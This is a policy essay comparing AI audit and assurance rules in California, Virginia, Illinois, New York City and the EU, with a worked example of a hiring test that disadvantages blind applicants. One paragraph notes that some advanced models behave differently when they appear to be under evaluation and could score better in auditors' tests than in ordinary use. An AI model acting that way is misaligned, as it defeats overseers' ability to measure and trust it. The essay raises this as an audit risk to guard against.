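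The agency must, "to the extent practicable", align its criteria with existing professional and regulatory standards for audits and assurance. For example, it could adopt the accountants' approach to conflicts of interest. It should also let companies reuse suitable reports prepared for similar requirements. Assurance standards don't answer technical questions, such as how to measure whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, so alignment will help less with those. The agency must convene working groups on these standards and criteria, with members including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

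### How SB 813 changed

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves summaries of the earlier versions, which would have given outside assessors a larger role:

| | 2025 bill | Mid-2026 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the assessors | The attorney general, who designates private organisations for three years at a time | A new state commission on AI standards and safety | The Government Operations Agency |
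| Criteria for judging AI | Each organisation writes its own plan for keeping risk acceptable | The commission writes minimum compliance standards and stricter safety standards | The agency considers existing standards but doesn't have to write any for AI systems |
| Effect in a lawsuit | A court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the evidence shows otherwise | After amendments in July, an audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case | An audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case |

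Suppose a user sues a chatbot company because its crisis protocol failed. Under the 2025 bill, a certificate would have created a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which the user would have had to rebut with evidence. Under the final law, the company can show the court a favourable audit, and the court decides how much weight to give it. The user could point out, for example, that the auditor never received three months of logs.

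The final rule is better for people harmed by AI, because a developer has less to gain from finding a lenient assessor. But it also gives companies less reason to volunteer for audits. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, explains in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that companies are supposed to opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity", but an audit provides little legal clarity if a court may discount it.

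The rule also applies only to audits that follow "a standard identified under this chapter". This made sense when a commission was going to publish standards, but the agency now only has to identify and consider existing ones, so lawyers may argue about which audits qualify. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization warned in its analysis of AB 1405 that auditors might have to testify or even become co-defendants if someone challenged their work as incomplete or inaccurate.

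Dropping the commission's standards was the largest loss, because California will have rules for auditors and a way to recognise skilled ones but still no official criteria for how safe an AI system must be. An IVO's proposed benchmarks could partly fill this gap if the agency examines them strictly and other auditors copy the ones it accepts.

### Should standards come before auditors?

The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed AB 1405 in 2025 as premature. They argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, qualified auditors and a system for overseeing them, so audits would be costly and inconsistent and could damage trust in auditing itself. They preferred to encourage voluntary assessments first. They also described the bill as imposing a mandatory audit regime, although it didn't require any company to have an audit.

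The Chamber also objected when SB 813 proposed a commission to write standards. It argued that seven people couldn't have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as healthcare and transport, and that established standards bodies draw on thousands of specialists over many years. This criticism is reasonable, but waiting for those bodies could take a long time, as the EU's standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for the AI Act.

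Supporters replied that a new profession needs some structure to grow. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would help document and improve auditors' practices. Oakland Privacy, another group, argued that new markets attract people to fill them, and that a registry would help companies that had never bought an audit find someone qualified. The committee also quoted the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised that auditors without agreed standards should "show their work" so that others can evaluate them. The published operating procedures do this to a limited extent.

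The Chamber's objection is weaker against AB 1405 than it would be against a law that required every company to pass an audit next year. A rule that auditors shouldn't check their own work doesn't depend on a technical standard for chatbots, and the 2029 start date leaves time for standards to develop. The Chamber's concern about trust is harder to answer, because a registry with no test of competence could make a poor auditor look better than it is.

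OpenAI and Anthropic supported both bills but want Congress to set national rules, according to MLex (2026). The trade group BSA still thinks California moved too soon. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that she expects other states to follow and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

### Virginia's study of licences

Virginia considered a stronger system than California's registry. As introduced, its bill HB 797 would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for licences to act as IVOs, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that passed only orders a study. Fathom (2026) announced in April that Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed it, after votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0.

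The Act, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission on technology and science to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission must consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, what other states do and how much a framework would cost. It has to study licences only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. Virginia does not currently require a licence to audit AI, but the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the process works as intended.

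### The ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, which would make outside oversight compulsory. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign evaluators to work inside frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them.

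The bill is only a proposal, and lawmakers may change it as much as they changed SB 813. If it passes in its current form, large developers won't choose their own evaluators. The state's emergency services office could also act on what evaluators find. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the office's emergency orders could suspend a model's training, use or release. A registered auditor under AB 1405 can only report a problem to the company that hired it.

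Congress could block AB 1405. According to MLex, the federal FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning third-party audits, among other matters. That would directly threaten the ASSURE Act, but AB 1405 might survive because its obligations fall on auditors instead of developers.

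## Scope, evidence and independence compared

Of the seven sets of rules, only the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires both reasonable assurance and broad access to the audited company. The table includes rules that aren't in force yet. The EU's rules on high-risk AI start to apply in December 2027, the Illinois audit in 2028 and California's registration duty in 2029.

| Rules | Subject | Criteria | Evidence and access | Assurance | Independence | Who sees the result | After a failure |
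|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants' standards (ISAE 3000) | Anything that suitable criteria can measure | Laws, recognised standards or criteria written for the engagement | Sufficient, appropriate evidence; access depends on the contract | Reasonable or limited | Auditor looks for five types of threat and addresses them | Client and other intended users | Qualified or adverse conclusion |
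| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | An organisation's AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 and the organisation's own policies | Interviews, observation and records; tests of the AI are optional | None stated | No consulting or internal audits for the client | Client gets the report; others can check the certificate | No certificate, or suspension or withdrawal |
| New York City | A hiring tool's results by sex and race | A formula with no pass mark | Data on applicants; no right to examine the software | None | No role in the tool; no job with the employer or vendor, or financial interest in them | Public gets a summary | Nothing for a low ratio; fines for having no audit |
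| EU DSA | A very large platform's compliance with its duties | The Act, often with the platform's own benchmarks | Data, systems, staff and premises | Reasonable | Limits on other services; ten-year maximum; no fee tied to the result | Regulators; public gets a version without confidential parts | Platform must respond within a month; the Commission can investigate and fine |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system before sale | Articles 9 to 15 and 17, or harmonised standards | Provider's own files; a notified body can get data and sometimes the model | None stated | None for self-assessment; strict separation for notified bodies | Authorities on request; public sees a database entry | Provider can't lawfully sell the system; fines |
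| Illinois | A large frontier developer's compliance with Section 10 | The Act and the developer's own framework | "Reasonably necessary" materials | None stated | No financial interest; no fee tied to the result | State and public get a redacted copy | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California (AB 1405) | Controls that AI needs to comply with state law | The relevant law, plus recognised standards if available | No right of access; auditor must report material gaps | None stated | No self-review; 12-month wait for some former employees | Audited company | No duty to fix the problem |

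Five of the seven don't set a level of assurance. An Illinois report and a California report could therefore both find that a company complied, even if one auditor did ten times as much work as the other.

### Shared principles and their exceptions

Most of the rules share five principles, each with exceptions: criteria set in advance, evidence for each conclusion, a competent auditor, some separation between the auditor and the audited party, and a written record.

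New York sets a formula in advance but doesn't set a pass mark, so auditors have no criteria for reaching a conclusion. An Illinois developer writes many of its own criteria and can change them during the year. In *Assessing AI* (2025), Bogen argues that clear criteria make an assessment easier to act on but shouldn't crowd out broader questions. A New York auditor who only applies the formula doesn't address those questions.

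Every rule that requires a conclusion also requires evidence, but most of that evidence comes from the audited company. Even genuine evidence can mislead if the auditor checks the wrong property. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored public web pages and found 298 whose content had changed between visits. Of these, 294 were exactly as long as before, so a check of length alone would have missed almost every change. An auditor who counts log entries without reading them takes a similar risk.

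ISO/IEC 42006 has the most detailed rules on competence. New York requires auditors to be objective but doesn't require any knowledge of hiring or AI, and California exempts accountants from its explicit requirement for specialised expertise. In *Going pro* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the institute also warns that a narrow or rigid definition of what auditors should know could miss risks and fall behind the technology. For example, four years of work in information technology won't necessarily teach an auditor how a blind person uses a website.

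Only the EU AI Act's self-assessment lets the people who built a system check it themselves. The other rules require some separation, but the audited company nearly always chooses and pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. Government institutes also test models, so "entirely" is too strong, but the criticism applies to most of the audits in the table. The main exceptions are under the AI Act, where a public authority or the Commission sometimes decides who assesses a system.

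LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money when they assess a developer. This would give insurers a reason to be strict about harms that lead to large claims. They would have less reason to worry about a hiring tool if rejected applicants never learned why they were turned down.

Voluntary rules on independence are sometimes stricter than the law. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) called for evaluators who work inside AI companies to have no other significant business with those companies. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed the letter. Illinois law does not expressly ban auditors from consulting for the developers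 they audit.

The forum's own standard for independent evaluations has different gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. California's law expressly covers recent jobs and pending offers, at least for people who held a relevant job at the company or negotiate for one during the audit.

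All the rules produce some written record, but a second auditor could not always use it. New York employers must publish a summary, which lets readers repeat the arithmetic but not check the data behind it. In Illinois, the developer can stop the auditor from keeping materials.

### How a method becomes a duty

A legislature that wants every audit of a hiring tool to include a test with disabled users could write the test into the rule, as New York did with its impact ratios. The rule might require ten people who use screen readers, which turn text into speech, to take the employer's online test with and without a time limit. Officials would then decide the method, and everyone could check whether an auditor had followed it. But officials would have to amend the rule if employers replaced online tests with video interviews. New York's rule appears not to have changed since 2023.

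The legislature could instead define concepts and leave the procedures to the auditor, as the EU did for large platforms in the Digital Services Act (DSA). For example, an auditor might have to obtain reasonable assurance that disabled applicants get a fair chance. The auditor could change the tests every year without asking anyone, but two auditors might choose tests too different to compare. The audited company might also decide part of the method, as happened under the DSA because auditors based their criteria on the platforms' benchmarks.

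A statute can also point to accepted standards without naming them, as Illinois does and as California does where suitable standards exist. The first auditors would then strongly influence the method, and a court might later have to decide whether their practice was good enough. The method could improve without a new law, but it could also become cheaper and worse. In *AI System Evaluations*, the NTIA, the US agency that advises the government on telecommunications, agreed that requiring audits without clear guidance is a problem. Respondents to its consultation disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before criteria had been agreed for everything the audits covered.

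Relying on a licensed profession leaves the decision to that profession's standard-setters. California does this in part by letting accountants follow the AICPA's rules on reports and independence. The AICPA can revise those rules without a vote by the state, although its current revision of the attestation standards won't apply until 2029. The rules also don't cover how to test a website with a screen reader, so an accountant would need an expert.

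Finally, a law can give legal effect to a named technical standard. Under the EU AI Act, the European standards bodies write the standard and the Commission decides whether to cite it. A standards committee could include both designers and users of accessible software. But the first standard took legal effect almost three and a half years after the Commission requested it, and a revised method would have to go through the committee and the Commission again.

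Hadfield and Clark object in *Regulatory Markets* that relying on industry for technical standards lets private parties make value judgements that accountable public bodies should make. One such judgement is how large a gap in pass rates an employer may tolerate. Under their alternative, governments would set priorities and license private regulators, and companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. These regulators could update their methods faster than a legislature could. But the public would decide the acceptable gap only if the government stated it precisely enough for a regulator to apply.

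### A hiring tool that rejects disabled applicants

Suppose an employer in New York City uses a vendor's timed online test to decide which applicants to interview. People who use screen readers need longer for each question. Of 1,000 applicants, 40 use a screen reader, half of them men and half women. Only two of these 40 pass (5%), compared with 480 of the other 960 (50%).

The city's bias audit would not reveal this. If 500 men and 500 women applied and equal numbers passed, 241 of each would get an interview. The selection rate would be 48.2% for both sexes, and the impact ratio would be 1.00. The ratios for race could also be 1.00.

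At a 2024 workshop, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties organisation, explained why the law leaves out disability. Advocates who asked were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). That answer is reasonable if the auditor has to calculate a ratio from job applications, because many applicants don't disclose a disability and disabilities differ greatly.

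A direct test would be much easier. The auditor could recruit ten screen-reader users who are as well qualified as the typical applicant. If the time limit did not disadvantage them, about five should pass, and the chance of fewer than two passing would be about 1%. If their true pass rate were 5%, that chance would be about 91%. The auditor could then remove the time limit to check whether it was the cause. This test would not cover other groups, such as applicants with dyslexia.

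From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require vendors to assess the risks to fundamental rights of any new AI hiring tool they sell in the EU. This gives them a chance to find a fault before anyone loses a job because of it, whereas Verma and colleagues point out that an outside audit after release can delay repairs while the harm spreads. A careful vendor would try the tool's test with a screen reader, but one that never thought of blind applicants could review its own files, find no problem and sign the declaration of conformity.

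If the vendor sought an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the auditor might notice that the vendor's impact assessment didn't mention disability. But the auditor would learn about the 5% pass rate only if somebody had already measured it or the auditor chose to run a test.

An accountant working under ISAE 3000 would find the fault if the criteria covered it. If the employer had promised that screen-reader users would pass at a rate at least 80% of everyone else's, the accountant would give a qualified or adverse conclusion, because the actual figure is 10% (5% divided by 50%). If the criteria covered only sex and race, the accountant would have to consider whether omitting disability made the criteria misleading, but might decide that it didn't.

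An employer in California could hire a registered auditor to check whether its controls prevent unlawful discrimination. A good auditor would include disability discrimination, but nobody has to commission the audit, and only the employer gets the report. A DSA auditor might examine how a large job site recommends vacancies but wouldn't examine an employer's test. An Illinois auditor would look for catastrophic risks.

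Under all these rules, someone has to think of disabled applicants before the auditor chooses the tests. The internal audit process that Raji and colleagues propose is more likely to prompt someone to do so, because its auditors begin by asking whom a product could harm.

### Do binding rules weaken audit methods?

New York's omission of disability supports the claim that binding rules reduce general methods to what officials can easily check. A ratio is easier to enforce than an open-ended search for harm, but CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law's scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

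Evaluators tend to choose easy measurements even when no law requires an evaluation. At the National Academies workshop, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described a review that found most AI evaluations examine models in isolation. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research observed that people usually measure what is easy rather than what is most important. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford added that the high cost of complex assessments can make less rigorous ones more attractive. These explanations apply equally to voluntary evaluations and compulsory audits.

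A broad law doesn't solve the problem either. Under the DSA, auditors found far more breaches of the easily checked duty to notify people about decisions than of the broad duty to assess systemic risks.

Binding rules can also strengthen a method. A researcher can recommend that auditors interview engineers and inspect internal systems, but the DSA obliges platforms to let them. Auditors must also justify their sample sizes, which few voluntary reports do. The claim is therefore convincing about what auditors measure, but not about their access to a company or how well they document their work.

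### Can voluntary methods change companies?

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a voluntary audit method that includes interviews with the people responsible at each stage of a system's life and a scale for judging both the process and its results. A trial on two AI systems provided early evidence that the method can identify specific faults. But both organisations had agreed to take part, so the trial doesn't show how well the method would work at a company that wanted to hide problems.

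Voluntary reports also often leave out information that readers need. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report describe the auditor, the scope, the methods, the auditor's access and resources, the integrity of the process and how others can review it. Most of the reports it examined omitted important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. Illinois will require auditors to disclose these conflicts.

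In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The research organisation GovAI reports in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the chief executives of several frontier developers have also committed to hosting evaluators inside their companies. It recommends that these evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. A company that has only made a promise can decline any of this, or withdraw access after a bad report.

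New York's law is binding, yet researchers found very few published audits. A voluntary certificate that a major customer requires may affect a company more than a law that officials rarely enforce. Voluntary methods can also become law. Accountants developed the idea of reasonable assurance long before the EU required it of platforms' auditors.

Miranda Bogen of CDT argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (*CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). This applies to compulsory audits too. In the hiring example, a New York employer could learn that blind applicants almost always fail and keep using the tool without breaking the audit law. A disability discrimination lawsuit might force a change, but a rejected applicant would first have to learn about the problem.

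### Michael Power's argument

Michael Power, an accounting professor, argues that audits change the organisations they examine. In work from 1996 that Verma and colleagues quote, he called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". Auditors can't observe most of what an organisation does, so the organisation produces files, controls and indicators for them to examine. Managers may then put more effort into the files than into the work itself.

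The Illinois law could have a similar effect by encouraging developers to make vaguer safety promises. In the hiring example, a vendor could set up an accessibility committee that meets every month and keeps minutes, and an auditor could confirm every meeting even though blind applicants continued to fail the test.

Defenders of audits can reply that many companies should become easier to audit. Deloitte needed a list of systems to verify LinkedIn's figures, for example, and that list would also help LinkedIn's own engineers. Verma and colleagues want developers to build logs, documentation and traceable data into AI from the start. They report that developers often treat documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry, so a company that isn't required to undergo audits may never produce it.

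Power's argument is also weaker when an auditor tests results directly. A vendor can write a policy to please the auditor, but if ten blind volunteers take the online test, the vendor can't easily improve their results without making the test more accessible. This may not hold for advanced models, because some behave differently when the user appears to work for an AI company. A developer could, perhaps unintentionally, train a model that does better in an auditor's tests than elsewhere. An auditor can reduce this risk by keeping the tests secret and comparing the results with records of ordinary use.

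I would therefore expect the problem to be worst where assessors mainly read documents the company wrote, as in the AI Act's self-assessment.

### Whom the audits protect

CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. All three warnings apply to some of the seven sets of rules.

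An Illinois auditor will examine how a developer manages catastrophic risk but won't have to decide whether its safety threshold is reckless. The audit's conclusion could therefore omit the most important cause of a disaster. The DSA covers the design of recommender systems, but its auditors have mostly checked whether platforms had a process for assessing the risks.

The rules also differ in which harms they cover. Illinois's rules leave out discrimination, and New York's leave out disability. According to Broadband Breakfast, CDT found that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. The AI Act covers both safety and fundamental rights, but it relies on most vendors of high-risk systems to check themselves.

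California's laws could protect companies more than the people their AI harms. A company may be able to show a court a favourable audit, but it doesn't have to publish any audit it commissions. It could pay for two audits and present only the better one, unless the other side obtained the less favourable one through the lawsuit.

CDT also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. This is unlikely to be a serious problem for developers in Illinois, where an audit costing $1 million would be at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that needs one. It could be a bigger problem for auditors in California, where a high registration fee could drive out a small laboratory that knows how to test software with blind users.
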